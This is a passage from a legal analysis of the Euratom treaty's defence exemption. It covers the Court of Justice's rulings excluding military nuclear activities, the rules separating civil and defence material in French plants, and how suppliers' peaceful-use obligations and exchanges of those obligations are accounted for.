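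In its ruling, the European Court of Justice observed that materials and installations for military purposes lie outside the treaty's scope, citing Articles 84 and 86. This was slightly broader than Article 84, which mentions only materials. The British government pointed to the same limit when it told parliament that the ruling concerned a convention on nuclear material for peaceful purposes (Hansard, 1978). If the Community's right to respond to unforeseen dangers comes from ownership, it has no such right over weapons plutonium, even when a state guards it badly.

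### Following 10 kg of plutonium

A hypothetical case shows how the articles work together. A French power reactor runs on enriched uranium that carries no peaceful-use obligation. A tonne of its spent fuel contains roughly 10 kg of plutonium, slightly more than the 8 kg the IAEA assumes a first bomb would need. A reprocessing plant separates the plutonium, and the French government then decides to use it in a weapon.

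| Stage | Who inspects | Who owns the plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It forms in the reactor fuel | Euratom | The Community |
| 2. The spent fuel travels to the reprocessing plant | Euratom, through transport records | The Community |
| 3. The plant separates the plutonium | Euratom | The Community |
| 4. The plutonium waits in the plant's store | Euratom | The Community |
| 5. The government reserves it for a weapon | Euratom | The Community |
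| 6. A defence workshop turns it into weapon parts | No outside body | Whoever French law names |
| 7. The finished parts wait at the workshop or travel to a base | Unclear | Unclear |
| 8. The weapon goes into a military store under an operational plan | No outside body | Whoever French law names |
| 9. France dismantles the weapon and sends the plutonium to a civil fuel plant | Euratom | The Community |

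The IAEA may also inspect the civil plants if France has offered them for inspection. Community ownership begins at stage 1, while the plutonium is still mixed with uranium and waste inside the fuel. The European Court of Justice noted that the treaty's definition of special fissile material matches that of the draft convention, whose definition covers anything that contains plutonium.

The Community has the most power at stages 3 and 4. The Commission must approve the plant's chemical process, to the extent that its safeguards task requires. Mildenstein points out that the IAEA has no comparable power to authorise what operators do. The Supply Agency has an option on the separated plutonium, and the Commission can require the plant to deposit any surplus in a supervised store.

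None of these powers would let the Community keep the plutonium out of the weapon. If the Commission has ordered the plant to deposit the plutonium, Article 80 requires its return "forthwith" to those concerned when they ask for it. Article 52 would probably prevent the agency from using its option to keep the plutonium from the army, because the agency may not discriminate against a lawful use. The Court's "right to dispose" does not obviously help either, since the Court described it as the foundation of the supply system, and the ban on discrimination is one of that system's rules.

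The answer changes if the uranium came from a supplier whose agreement with Euratom required peaceful use. The Commission would then have to prevent the transfer at stage 5 and could ultimately order the withdrawal of the material. It would need to act quickly, because the last paragraph of Article 84 makes no exception for material under a supplier's conditions. Read literally, that paragraph would keep inspectors out once special processing had begun, even though France was breaking a promise the Community had made. The Commission would still know from its own records that 10 kg was missing.

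At stage 9 the Community regains ownership automatically, just as it lost it. The plutonium no longer serves defence, so safeguards apply to it again, and the Community owns it because a member state produced it and inspectors may check it. The exemption therefore lasts only while the material serves defence, so time in a warhead does not exempt plutonium permanently.

### The uncertain moment of exit

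The change between stages 5 and 6 is less sharp in the treaty than in the table, because Article 84 does not define "special processing", which has at least two plausible meanings.

The phrase could cover any industrial step that a state takes for defence, including enriching uranium for a bomb or reprocessing fuel to obtain plutonium for one. If France had decided before stage 3 to use the 10 kg in a weapon, the material would leave safeguards on entering the reprocessing line. Or the phrase could cover only work that has no civil counterpart, such as casting and machining plutonium into the core of a bomb. Inspectors would then follow the plutonium through reprocessing, even if all of it were meant for weapons.

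The broader meaning gets some support from a 2006 judgment. Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006) reports that the Court held that "processing" in Article 75 includes enrichment. But that article deals with supply, and the word "specially" does not qualify the processing there. The narrower meaning fits Article 84 better. If every step for a military customer counted as special, the word would add very little, and the rule against discrimination would hardly affect military material. The French version, one of the original four, also favours the narrower meaning, because *façonnage spécial* suggests shaping or fabrication more than chemical treatment.

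Even an agreed definition of special processing would not settle when it starts. It might start when a lorry carrying plutonium leaves the civil store, when the lorry reaches the defence workshop, or when a technician puts the plutonium into a furnace. Plutonium could spend months in the workshop's vault before anyone works on it. If special processing starts only at the furnace, the plutonium in the vault would still be under safeguards, and Euratom could demand entry to a weapons plant to count it.

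There is a second gap at stage 7. The exemption covers material during special processing, and afterwards once it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. It therefore doesn't cover finished parts on a factory shelf or in a convoy, or spare parts in a military depot that no operational plan covers. Under a literal reading, finished bomb components would be subject to inspection while in transit. The drafters are very unlikely to have wanted that, so the sensible interpretation is that the exemption continues from the start of processing until the material returns to civil use. This interpretation has to rest on the purpose of the article, because the wording does not provide for it.

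Article 84 has no procedure for resolving these doubts. It does not require a state to notify the Commission that it is withdrawing material, declare how much, or obtain consent. The Commission can still use its general powers. Operators must keep records of what they ship, so it can establish that 10 kg left the civil store on a certain day. If it suspects a false claim of defence use, it can issue a directive to the state and then go straight to the Court. But if the claim is true, inspectors have no right to see the plutonium, so the Commission would have to persuade the judges that the claim was false without having inspected the plutonium.

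The regulation on operators' records and reports fills some of these gaps. The European Union text also allows the Council to adapt the safeguards procedures when circumstances change, but only by a unanimous vote, so France could block any exit procedure proposed this way.

### Secret information

The drafters were much more careful about secret information than about secret material. Military patents were still a problem in November 1956, and Articles 24 to 27 of the finished treaty deal with them and with sensitive research.

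If the Commission considers that a result of the Community's own research could harm a member's defence interests, it applies a provisional security grading and informs the governments. They have three months to respond, after which the highest grading any of them has requested applies. A single government can therefore keep a result secret, and only the Council, acting unanimously, can change the grading. The EAEC Council's *Regulation No 3 implementing Article 24 of the Treaty* (1958) contains the rules on the gradings.

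The European Union text lets a government that forwards a patent application to the Commission ask for secrecy on defence grounds. The Commission still passes the application to the other governments, which must protect it at the level requested. The government that asked for secrecy can refuse to let companies or individuals receive the application from the Commission or use the invention, but only for defence reasons. An inventor who wants to file a classified application outside the Community needs the consent of all the members, and a government that does not reply within six months counts as having agreed. The state that asked for secrecy is responsible for compensating the inventor for any damage.

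A government that wants to keep a nuclear patent secret must request this through a procedure with deadlines, and the Council can overturn the result by unanimous vote. Article 84 imposes no comparable steps on a government that removes enough plutonium for a bomb. Secrecy cannot fully explain the difference, because a state could report the weight and date of a withdrawal without revealing anything about the weapon's design. Bourgès-Maunoury himself had been willing to declare the quantities.

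### Why only France and Britain could use it for weapons

The exemption is open to every member on the same terms, so the difference between France and the others comes from commitments outside the treaty.

Adenauer's 1954 declaration made West Germany the first founding member barred from producing nuclear weapons at home, so it had no lawful production there to which it could apply the exemption. The declaration did not bind the other founding members. When the treaty took effect in 1958, Italy or the Netherlands could have started a weapons programme and claimed the exemption for its material on the same terms as France. The declaration also covered only manufacture in West Germany, which is why the West German government could discuss a joint weapons project with France and Italy in 1957 and 1958.

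The Non-Proliferation Treaty removed this possibility for every member except the nuclear-weapon states. Members that joined as non-nuclear-weapon states in the 1970s gave up nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspection as well as Euratom's. Euratom, Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in April 1973, according to a Community legal text on Lexploria, a legal database. The agreement took effect in February 1977. Another text on Lexploria lists Greece, Spain, Portugal, Austria, Finland and Sweden among the parties and describes the agreement as covering members "which have no nuclear weapons of their own".

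France and Britain were not among the signatories. France stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, when it joined as a nuclear-weapon state. Britain already had nuclear weapons when it entered Euratom in 1973. It could use the exemption until it left on 31 January 2020, and Euratom rules still applied until the end of that year. France is now the only member that can lawfully apply the exemption to weapons material.

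Submarine fuel is a partial exception. The Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices, but not military reactors. A Euratom member without nuclear weapons that built a nuclear-powered submarine could argue that Article 84 exempted its fuel both during manufacture and at a naval base. Mildenstein writes that all material in these countries remains under Euratom safeguards. This is correct in practice because none of them has built such a submarine, although Article 84 would not prevent them from doing so.

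## How the Court of Justice extended the military exclusion

The defence exemption in Article 84 belongs to the treaty's safeguards chapter and covers only certain material at certain stages. The treaty's health chapter has no such exemption. It requires members to follow common radiation standards and to send the Commission their plans for disposing of radioactive waste, and the Council has used it to make rules on preparing the public for accidents. The Commission concluded that the health chapter applied to naval reactors as well as to power stations, and sued the United Kingdom twice on that basis. It lost both cases, in 2005 and 2006, when the European Court of Justice held that the treaty does not cover military uses of nuclear energy at all.

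### The dispute over British military sites

An English judge had reached the same conclusion earlier. The Environment Agency had authorised AWE Management, which ran Britain's atomic weapons establishments, to dispose of radioactive waste from two sites. Opponents argued that a Euratom directive required the agency to ask first whether the activity producing the waste was justified. Law Gazette's *Environment* reports that Mr Justice Turner dismissed their claim on 29 March 2001. According to Estates Gazette, he found it striking that neither the treaty's recitals nor its list of tasks mentioned nuclear weapons, although a few powers already had them in 1957. He also relied on Ruling 1/78, which he took to show that Euratom's real concern was a common market in civil nuclear goods.

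The Commission rejected this judgment in September 2001, in a written answer to a parliamentary question. Geoff Hoon, the British defence secretary, replied that the government noted the Commission's views but still held that the treaty did not apply to military activities (Hansard, 2001). Two years later the Commission also referred the United Kingdom to the Court over waste from refitting and refuelling nuclear submarines at Devonport, as Agence Europe's *Commission refers United Kingdom to Court of Justice* (2003) records. A separate case, about a much smaller reactor, settled the question.

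### The reactor at Greenwich

From 1962 to 1996 the British Ministry of Defence ran a 10-kilowatt reactor called Jason at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, where the navy used it to train staff and research submarine propulsion. When the ministry decommissioned the reactor, the Commission asked for general data on the plan for disposing of its waste. Article 37 of the treaty requires members to supply such data so that the Commission can judge whether the waste might contaminate another member state. The British government refused, and the Commission brought case C-61/03.

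The Commission argued that protection against radiation was an indivisible objective, according to InforMEA. Waste from a naval reactor can contaminate a neighbouring country's water as easily as waste from a civil one, so Article 37 had to cover both. The Court's earlier rulings gave this argument some support. In 1991 it had stressed the need for coherent and effective protection of the public against ionising radiation, whatever the source. In a later case about an international safety convention, it held that Euratom had powers over the siting, design, construction and operation of nuclear installations, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The United Kingdom answered that the treaty covered only civil uses, and France supported it.

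Before the judges decide a case of this kind, one of the Court's advocates general gives an independent opinion. Leendert Geelhoed advised them to find against the United Kingdom. Nuclear Engineering International reported his view that governments had to give the Commission information about decommissioning military reactors unless doing so would compromise "the essential interests of national security".

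The Court did not follow him. On 12 April 2005 a Grand Chamber of 13 judges dismissed the action and ordered the Commission to pay the British government's costs. They held that Article 37 did not oblige the United Kingdom to supply the data, because the treaty does not apply to military activities at all. In *TJCE*, a commentary on the two cases, the Spanish legal scholar Verdú Baeza (2006) writes that nobody had put the question so clearly to the Court since 1957, despite the controversy over French nuclear tests.

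### Whether specific exceptions imply general coverage

The Commission's argument from the text began with the treaty's defence exceptions. Article 84 exempts some defence material from safeguards, and Articles 24 to 27 let governments keep sensitive research and patents secret. The Commission argued that these clauses would have been unnecessary if the treaty had never applied to military activity. It inferred that the treaty covers military activity wherever no clause exempts it, which would include the whole health chapter.

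The Court started instead from the Euratom treaty's lack of a general security exception. The six governments signed that treaty on the same day as the treaty creating the European Economic Community, later known as the EC Treaty, which does have such an exception. The clause, reprinted by SIGMA, a public-administration programme of the OECD and the EU, lets a member withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It also lets a member take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the production of and trade in arms. Britain and France argued that governments could not conceivably have given up such protection by implication in a field as sensitive as military nuclear energy, and so must have assumed that the Euratom treaty did not apply to it.

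The judges accepted this argument and added that applying the treaty to military installations and research programmes could compromise essential defence interests. They also cited the preamble, which refers to the cause of peace and the peaceful development of atomic energy. The preamble is weak evidence because a treaty that promotes peaceful uses can still require a navy to report its waste.

The strength of the main argument depends on how one states its premise. In InforMEA's summary, the Euratom treaty contains no derogations specifically intended to safeguard national defence. That is hard to reconcile with Article 84, which refers to defence requirements, or with the secrecy rules, which refer to defence interests. Verdú Baeza reports the narrower premise that the treaty has no rules under which a state may invoke and protect its essential defence interests. This is true if it means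 that the treaty lacks a general clause like the one in the EC Treaty. But it doesn't show that the drafters excluded military activity from the treaty. They may have dealt with defence chapter by chapter, adding exceptions where they expected a conflict and letting the other rules apply to everyone.

The negotiating history gives some support to this second explanation. In his letter of October 1956, Bourgès-Maunoury named health protection among the chapters that military uses affected, and asked for explicit exceptions wherever the general clauses would hinder weapons work. The final treaty has exceptions for patents and inspection but none for health. Perhaps the negotiators thought that radiation standards would not interfere with building a bomb. On the other hand, a French government that had fought so hard over inspection is unlikely to have knowingly let the Commission review the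 waste plans of its weapons plants.

There is a better argument for the Court's conclusion than the one based on the missing security clause. Even a treaty limited to civil uses needs rules for when material stops being civil and for civil research that turns out to have military value. Article 84 and the secrecy provisions can both be read as such rules, in which case they are not superfluous and the Commission's inference fails. But this reading does not fit Article 84 perfectly, because the article keeps material under inspection after a state has set it aside for defence, until special processing begins. The treaty therefore does apply to some material with a military purpose.

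The Court had also reasoned differently about the EC Treaty. In *Sirdar*, the European Court of Justice (1999) held that decisions on organising the armed forces do not fall entirely outside Community law. It declined to read a general public-security exception into the treaty beyond its specific ones, and it upheld the exclusion of women from the Royal Marines only after examining it under the equal-treatment rules. If specific exceptions imply general coverage in the EC Treaty, Article 84 should be some evidence of general coverage in the Euratom treaty too.

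Stéphane Gervasoni, a French lawyer cited by Verdú Baeza, thought the result was hard to foresee, even for Britain and France. But he placed it in a line of recent cases, including *Dory* (2003) and *Baldinger* (2004), in which the Court declined to examine alleged discrimination because national defence was involved. The 2005 judgment is therefore easier to reconcile with those cases than with *Sirdar*.

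The judges were probably right that no government in 1957 meant to put its weapons plants under the Commission, but it does not follow that none of the treaty's rules apply to naval bases. Geelhoed's solution would have protected military secrets and kept the duty to report ordinary waste data. The treaty contains no general exception for essential security interests, so he had to supply one, but the Court also had to supply its general military exclusion, which is much wider.

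### The submarine at Gibraltar

The second case, C-65/04, tested whether the exclusion covered information that was hardly secret. In May 2000 the British nuclear-powered submarine HMS Tireless arrived in Gibraltar with a leak in its reactor's primary cooling circuit, from a crack at the joint between two pipes. It had already released an unknown quantity of contaminated water into the Mediterranean. The navy reclassified the port as suitable for nuclear repairs only after the submarine had moored. The repairs lasted until May 2001.

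British rules for such a berth called for a protection zone with a 10 km radius. Most of the people within that distance lived in Spain, in a built-up area of more than 200,000 inhabitants. Verdú Baeza writes that the zone excluded them and that they had no emergency procedures or information of their own. Environmental groups from both sides of the border complained to the Commission.

The Commission relied on Article 5(3) of a 1989 Euratom directive, which requires governments to tell people in advance what health measures would apply in a radiological emergency. The British government replied in late 2000 that Euratom rules did not apply to military uses, and that in any case there was an adequate emergency plan, which people could read in Gibraltar's public library. Verdú Baeza found that Gibraltar has no library of that name, and could not find the plan in either library open to the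 public. By May 2002 the government had dropped the second argument and was relying only on the military exclusion. The Commission sued in February 2004, before the Greenwich judgment.

France again intervened on the British side. Spain usually joined cases that touched on Gibraltar, but it stayed out of this one and had refused the Andalusian regional government's request to bring its own case against the United Kingdom. Verdú Baeza argues that Spain's absence narrowed the case. The Commission raised only the question of informing the public under the existing Gibraltar plan, so nobody asked the Court what duties a state has to its neighbours when an accident could cross the border.

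Geelhoed also gave the opinion in this case, on 1 December 2005, and tried to distinguish it from the first. He considered whether the earlier ruling might apply only to Article 37, since the 1989 directive rested on Article 31, which covers basic radiation standards. He rejected this because the Court had excluded military activities from the whole treaty. He then compared the information at stake in the two cases. An expert might reconstruct features of a military reactor from detailed waste data, but the directive required only basic facts about radiation, emergency measures and how to behave. The British government could have met its duty by posting a copy of the emergency plan to the Gibraltar residents who might be affected, without threatening any vital defence interest.

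Advocate General Geelhoed nevertheless advised the judges to dismiss the action, because they had deliberately chosen a categorical rule earlier that year. According to Agence Europe's *Advocate General Geelhoed regrets people were not informed about nuclear submarine* (2005), he regretted the outcome for the public.

The Court agreed with him on 9 March 2006. Only the military source of the nuclear energy mattered. The judges held that military uses of nuclear energy fall outside all the provisions of the treaty, and that a directive cannot apply more widely than the treaty article it is based on. The United Kingdom therefore had no duty under the directive to inform people who might be affected while it repaired a nuclear submarine. The Court had originally justified the exclusion by the risk to essential defence interests, but after this judgment a government does not have to show that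 risk.

### What the rulings changed for France

Article 84's narrow exemption for certain defence material now sits within a general exclusion of military activities from the treaty. Before 2005, the Commission could argue that Article 84 exempted this material only from safeguards and that the rest of the treaty applied to French military sites. The Court rejected that argument in two rulings. France does not have to send the Commission its plans for waste from military reactors or weapons workshops, and Euratom's radiation standards and emergency-information rules do not bind it at a submarine base. French law may impose similar duties, but the Commission cannot enforce them. Britain won both cases, and since it left Euratom, France has been the main beneficiary.

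The effect on safeguards is less certain, because neither case concerned them. The better view is that Article 84 still decides when material leaves inspection, while the general exclusion governs military activities that no specific rule addresses. France could argue that plutonium becomes military, and so leaves the treaty, as soon as the government reserves it for a weapon, but then Article 84's requirement of special processing would have no purpose. The rulings also make it easier to justify exempting finished weapon parts on a factory shelf or in a convoy. Article 84 does not clearly exempt these parts, but they are plainly part of a military activity.

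Member states must still report the overall level of radioactivity in their air, water and soil, and Geelhoed noted that this necessarily includes radioactivity from military sites. The Commission can therefore learn that a river has become more radioactive, but it has no right under Euratom to see a military disposal plan beforehand.

### What the Court left to other law

In both judgments the Court stated that its reading did not make it less important to protect people and the environment from military nuclear hazards. Because the Euratom treaty offered no specific instrument for that protection, the Court did not rule out measures under the EC Treaty, whose successor is now the main source of EU environmental law. Verdú Baeza describes the EC Treaty as a safety net against the absurd result that no European health rule would apply to military nuclear energy.

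The Court mentioned only a possible legal basis for new rules, and Nuclear Engineering International pointed out that the Commission would need the Council's support. The Court also cited a weak precedent, a 1990 judgment that had accepted only that trade measures could take account of radioactive contamination. In 1991 it had held that protection against such contamination should be based on Article 31 of the Euratom treaty, which it has now ruled does not apply to military cases. The proposed legal basis may still hold, because EU law can apply where Euratom has no specific rule, as Mildenstein explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin.

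A rule made under the EC Treaty would also have been subject to that treaty's security clause. Governments would have had to supply information about military sites unless they considered disclosure contrary to their essential security interests. Geelhoed had proposed something close to this for Euratom in the Greenwich case, but the EC Treaty route would have required new legislation.

Spain and the United Kingdom reached a partial agreement on Gibraltar in letters dated 27 February and 8 March 2006, the second dated the day before the judgment. Verdú Baeza considers the agreement clearly insufficient. The United Kingdom could still repair nuclear submarines in the port, and the letters set no clear criteria for what to tell people living around the bay.

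## How civil and military material are kept apart in French plants

The Euratom treaty exempts material for defence but has no rules for plants that handle civil and military material at the same time or in turn. Those rules are in the regulation on what operators must record and report. Article 39 of the latest version, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (2025), applies only to France. It lets France decide what belongs to defence and keeps the civil material in mixed plants under safeguards. The rules for material and plants that France may later put to defence use depend on an agreement between France and the Commission.

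### What Article 39 covers

The operator of an ordinary civil plant must describe it to the Commission, including its layout, capacity and flows of material, at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The Commission then adopts a decision that divides the plant into accounting areas, where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves. The decision also sets the measurement points, the stocktaking schedule and the use of devices such as seals and cameras. The operator then keeps accounts for each area, reports all changes every month and takes stock every calendar year.

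In France these duties depend on what the plant and its material are for:

| | Plant description | Accounts and reports | Who settles the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material or plants assigned to defence | None | None | France |
| Material or plants "liable to be assigned" to defence | As agreed | As agreed | France and the Commission together |
| Plants that alternate between civil material and material liable to be assigned | Required | Required for the civil material | The Commission, after consulting France and the operator |
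| Plants that handle civil and defence material at once | Required, with exceptions for national security | Required for the civil material | The Commission, after consulting France and the operator |
| Wholly civil plants | Required | Required for all material | The Commission, after consulting France and the operator |

The same categories apply to parts of plants, so one workshop on a civil site can be exempt while inspectors visit the building next door.

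The Commission only has to consult France before it decides on the accounting areas and measurement points for civil material in a mixed plant, but it needs France's agreement for material liable to be assigned. Article 39 has no provision for disagreement, so France can in effect veto any procedure for that material.

A few duties do not apply anywhere in France, even at wholly civil plants. French operators need not give 200 days' notice before processing material that they have already declared as waste, and they need not report each year where they have moved solidified waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium. France also does not have to provide general descriptions of its nuclear sites. The other members have these duties largely because of a protocol they signed with the IAEA. *Safeguards in France* (Bonino and Oddou 2019), written by French officials, describes Euratom's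 controls in France as identical to those in members without nuclear weapons. This is nearly right for civil material, apart from these exceptions.

### Who decides what is for defence

The regulation exempts material that "the nuclear-weapon Member State", now France, has assigned to meet defence requirements. France therefore decides alone which material is exempt. Neither the regulation nor the treaty requires notice or limits the quantity.

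The Commission still learns when material leaves civil use, but the report can arrive weeks later. Suppose France assigns 10 kg of plutonium from an ordinary civil store to defence use. The store's operator has to report the reduction within 15 days of the end of the month, so if the plutonium leaves on the first of the month, the Commission may not hear of it for about six weeks. The delay is harmless if France was free to assign the plutonium, but if a supplier had reserved it for peaceful use, a defence workshop could have begun processing it before the Commission knew it had left.

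The treatment of material that is only liable to be assigned is less clear, because the regulation does not define the phrase. Its preamble states only that some French plants and materials are "liable to be involved in the production cycle for defence needs". The regulation provides no test for identifying them, such as the plant's history, the grade of the plutonium or the existence of a military order. The agreed procedures presumably determine which plants and materials qualify and how much operators report.

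The regulation does not require France or the European Commission to publish those procedures, which govern France's most sensitive plants, and they are probably not public, at least in full. When the Commission proposed the new regulation in 2023, it gave the sensitivity of safeguards information as one reason for not holding a public consultation. It does have to publish its guidelines for operators of plants across the EU. A joint statement by the Council and the Commission describes these guidelines as non-binding.

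### How the rules have changed since 1976

These categories go back to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) No 3227/76* (1976), which replaced two regulations from 1959. They then applied to France and the United Kingdom. A new regulation in 2005, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, kept them almost word for word and added the exceptions for waste and site descriptions. The 2025 version made more changes:

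| | 1976 and 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the procedures for material liable to be assigned | The Commission, with the state's agreement | The Commission and France together |
| Inspectors' powers under those procedures | Not mentioned | Inspectors may still check civil material and enforce Article 77 |
| Plants that operators are dismantling | Not mentioned | The procedures must cover them |
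| Shipping documents | No special rule | Operators may show inspectors other records instead, if the two sides agree case by case |
| Plants that store civil and defence material together | Not named | Named as mixed plants |
| Changes to the design of a mixed plant | Operators must declare them | Not on the list of duties |

The new wording on who defines the procedures probably matters little, since the European Commission needed France's consent before 2025 as well. The rule on dismantling is more useful, because a plant once used for defence can contain nuclear material in its pipes and waste long after it closes, and someone has to decide whether that material is now civil. The Commission attributed the changes on dismantling and shipping documents to experience in applying safeguards.

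The duty to declare design changes may have been left out for mixed plants by accident. In the 2005 regulation, it was in the article on time limits for describing a plant, and that article applied to mixed plants. The Commission moved the duty to a new Article 5, but the list for mixed plants in Article 39 does not mention Article 5. The Commission's decision for each plant partly closes the gap, because it has to specify which changes need advance notice. But inspectors rely on accurate plans to know where material could leave a building, so it would have been better to keep the duty in the regulation.

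The Council also narrowed the Commission's proposal. Under the December 2023 draft, the agreed procedures could not affect inspectors' ability "to apply safeguards". Member governments discussed the text in the first half of 2024, and by June the revised draft protected only the ability to apply safeguards "on the civil nuclear materials". A new paragraph in the preamble also confined inspections to the purposes of the treaty's safeguards chapter. Both changes are in the final regulation.

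The extra words could matter because Article 39 distinguishes civil material from material that is assigned or liable to be assigned. On that reading, material liable to be assigned is not civil, so the new guarantee does not protect the inspectors' right to check it. France and the Commission may have agreed to thorough checks anyway, but the regulation no longer clearly guarantees them, although the 2023 draft would have.

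### The regulation and the narrower treaty exemption

The regulation exempts more than Article 84 of the treaty does. It exempts plants as well as material, and it exempts material once France has assigned it to defence, even if special processing has not begun. If France assigns plutonium to a weapon in January and starts work on it in June, the treaty keeps the plutonium under safeguards until June, but the regulation's reporting duties end in January.

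A regulation cannot amend the treaty it is based on. One way to reconcile the regulation with the treaty is to read "assigned" narrowly, so that assignment takes effect only when special processing starts. The clause on alternating plants gives this reading some support, because it describes their defence campaigns as using material "liable to be assigned", which suggests that material can go through a whole campaign before France assigns it.

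Another way is to separate reporting from inspection. The regulation mainly governs what operators record and report, while the inspectors' right of access comes from the treaty. In theory, inspectors could ask to see the plutonium between January and June even though nobody had to report it. But they would have trouble finding it without reports, and France could reply that the Court excluded military activities from the treaty altogether in 2005.

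The broader wording has probably governed practice since 1976. France benefits from it, the Commission wrote it and the Council approved it three times. In 2023, the Commission described Article 77 as a duty to prevent the diversion of "civil nuclear materials", although the article does not contain the word "civil". The practical boundary has therefore moved from the physical start of special processing to a decision by the French government.

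### Keeping accounts in a mixed plant

A plant that alternates between civil and defence campaigns is the simpler case, because inspectors can in principle measure the civil material before the defence campaign starts. Suppose 100 kg of civil plutonium enters such a plant and 98 kg leaves as product. The other 2 kg is still in pipes and tanks. Unless the operator measures it or flushes it out, some of it may leave with the product of the next defence campaign.

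The regulation does not specifically require a stocktaking when a plant switches between civil and military use. It generally requires one every calendar year, no more than 14 months after the last, and the operator must announce the programme 40 days ahead. The Commission can set a stricter schedule in its decision for the plant, and the French procedures may do the same. Much of the protection for civil material in such a plant therefore depends on documents that the regulation does not require anyone to publish.

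When a plant processes civil and defence material together, the two may be physically mixed, and the operator has to divide them in the accounts. If 100 kg of civil plutonium and 50 kg of defence plutonium go through the same line and 147 kg comes out, the plant has lost 3 kg. Dividing the loss in proportion leaves 98 kg of civil product and 49 kg of defence product. If the operator attributed the whole loss to the civil side, the accounts would show 97 kg and 50 kg, and 1 kg would have moved to defence without a recorded transfer. Inspectors who saw only the civil accounts would find a loss of 3 kg from 100 kg, which they might accept as a normal process loss.

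They would also know less about the plant than about a civil one, because the operator may leave parts of the plant out of its description for reasons of national security, and the state may restrict access to those parts. Gaps in the description make it harder to rule out a pipe or door through which material could bypass the measurement points.

The duty to account for material is stricter than the duty to describe the plant, because it covers all civil material in a mixed plant and has no special exception for national security. When a British MP asked in 2004 how the 1976 rule had worked in mixed plants, the minister Nigel Griffiths replied that these plants provided accounts and associated information for "all the safeguarded nuclear material" there (Hansard, 2004). His reply confirms that operators of British mixed plants reported to Euratom, but it does not explain the difficult part,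 which is how they divided material between the safeguarded and unsafeguarded accounts.

France has little reason to falsify these accounts to obtain plutonium for weapons, because it can openly assign civil plutonium to weapons unless a supplier has placed it under a peaceful-use obligation. Dividing the material correctly therefore matters most to the foreign suppliers, who have no inspectors of their own in the Euratom system and rely on the Commission's accounts.

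### How suppliers' conditions limit what France can assign

The peaceful-use obligation is the main legal limit on France's freedom to assign material, as Bourgès-Maunoury foresaw in 1956.

Operators give each quantity of obligated material a code that identifies the agreement it falls under. The code must appear in their accounts, stock lists and monthly reports, and in advance notices of imports and exports. If an agreement requires the supplier's consent for a transfer, the transfer can take place only after the Commission confirms that the supplier has consented.

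Since 1976 the regulations have allowed operators to mix materials with different obligations unless the supplier's agreement forbids it, so the coded material doesn't need a separate tank or store. Once materials are mixed, the obligation applies to a quantity in the accounts, because nobody can follow particular atoms through a chemical plant.

The proportionality principle determines how large that quantity is after mixing. If an operator mixes 60 kg of obligated plutonium with 40 kg of free plutonium, 60% of everything that comes out is obligated, including waste and losses. Suppose the process yields 90 kg of product and 10 kg of waste:

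| | Obligated | Free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material going in | 60 kg | 40 kg | 100 kg |
| Product | 54 kg | 36 kg | 90 kg |
| Waste | 6 kg | 4 kg | 10 kg |

Without this rule, the operator could have attributed all 10 kg of waste to the supplier's material. That would have left 50 kg of obligated product and 40 kg of free product, so the supplier would have lost control of 4 kg of usable plutonium.

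The principle also applies when a reactor turns uranium into plutonium. If 60% of the uranium in a power station's fuel is obligated, 60% of the plutonium that forms in it is obligated too. A tonne of spent fuel with 10 kg of plutonium would contain 4 kg that France could assign to defence. Two tonnes would contain 8 kg, which the IAEA assumes is enough for a first bomb.

### Exchanging obligations

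In the example with 90 kg of product, France could not remove 36 kg and treat it all as free, because 60% of each batch is obligated. A batch of 36 kg would include 21.6 kg of obligated plutonium, and the remaining 54 kg would include 21.6 kg of free plutonium.

The operator could ask the Commission to exchange the obligations on these two quantities of 21.6 kg. If the Commission agreed, the batch of 36 kg would be entirely free and the remaining 54 kg entirely obligated. No plutonium would have moved, and the total obligated to the supplier would still be 54 kg. But France could assign a complete batch to defence, including plutonium that may have come from the supplier's material.

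Exchanges can also involve material in different plants or countries. The two quantities must be equivalent under the relevant agreement, whose criteria can cover weight, category, isotopic composition, and physical and chemical form. Without such criteria, an operator could move an obligation from weapon-grade plutonium to the same weight of power-station plutonium, which is harder to use in a bomb. The operator must justify the exchange to the Commission in detail and state the intended use of the material afterwards.

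The regulation does not forbid an exchange that would free material for weapons. A supplier's agreement might forbid it, and the Commission can attach conditions. The Commission would at least know the declared purpose before the exchange, rather than learning of it from a monthly report.

Some operators may also use pool accounting, if the Commission authorises it. They report the individual batches under one common code and send the Commission a monthly total for each obligation. If a pool holds 50 tonnes of Canadian-obligated uranium, 30 tonnes of Australian-obligated uranium and 20 tonnes of free uranium, the operator must keep those totals correct but does not have to assign an obligation to any particular drum.

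The European Commission said its new article on pools and exchanges was consistent with longstanding practice. The 2025 regulation mainly put that practice into law and added a standard form for exchange requests, which has applied since December 2025.

Bonino and Oddou, who worked for the French government's technical committee on Euratom, describe a three-layer system for verifying peaceful-use commitments. Both Euratom and the French authorities keep accounts of foreign material, which makes a mistake or false entry by a single operator easier to detect. This offers less protection against a decision by the French government to break a commitment, because the government keeps one of the two sets of accounts.

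The regulation also applies only to nuclear material, although a supplier may attach conditions to equipment or technology too. The Commission's 2023 draft would have required operators to report transfers of such items and send an annual inventory. Member governments removed that requirement, so the safeguards accounts do not show whether a plant that does defence work uses foreign equipment meant for civil purposes.

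Even perfect accounts would not prevent foreign supplies from helping the weapons programme indirectly. Suppose French power stations need 100 tonnes of uranium a year and France has 100 tonnes of its own that it may use for any purpose. If it imports 60 tonnes for the power stations, it can use 60 tonnes of its own for defence, even though all the imported uranium stays in peaceful use. A supplier could prevent this only by limiting its exports or by obtaining promises about France's own uranium as well.

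### The agreement with the IAEA

The IAEA inspects some French civil plants under a voluntary agreement with France and the Community. The agreement took effect on 12 September 1981, and an additional protocol has supplemented it since 30 April 2004.

France offers civil material for inspection, and the IAEA chooses where to inspect. Agreements of this kind let the state withdraw material on specified terms, so the IAEA checks that the offered material is either still in peaceful use or has been withdrawn on those terms.

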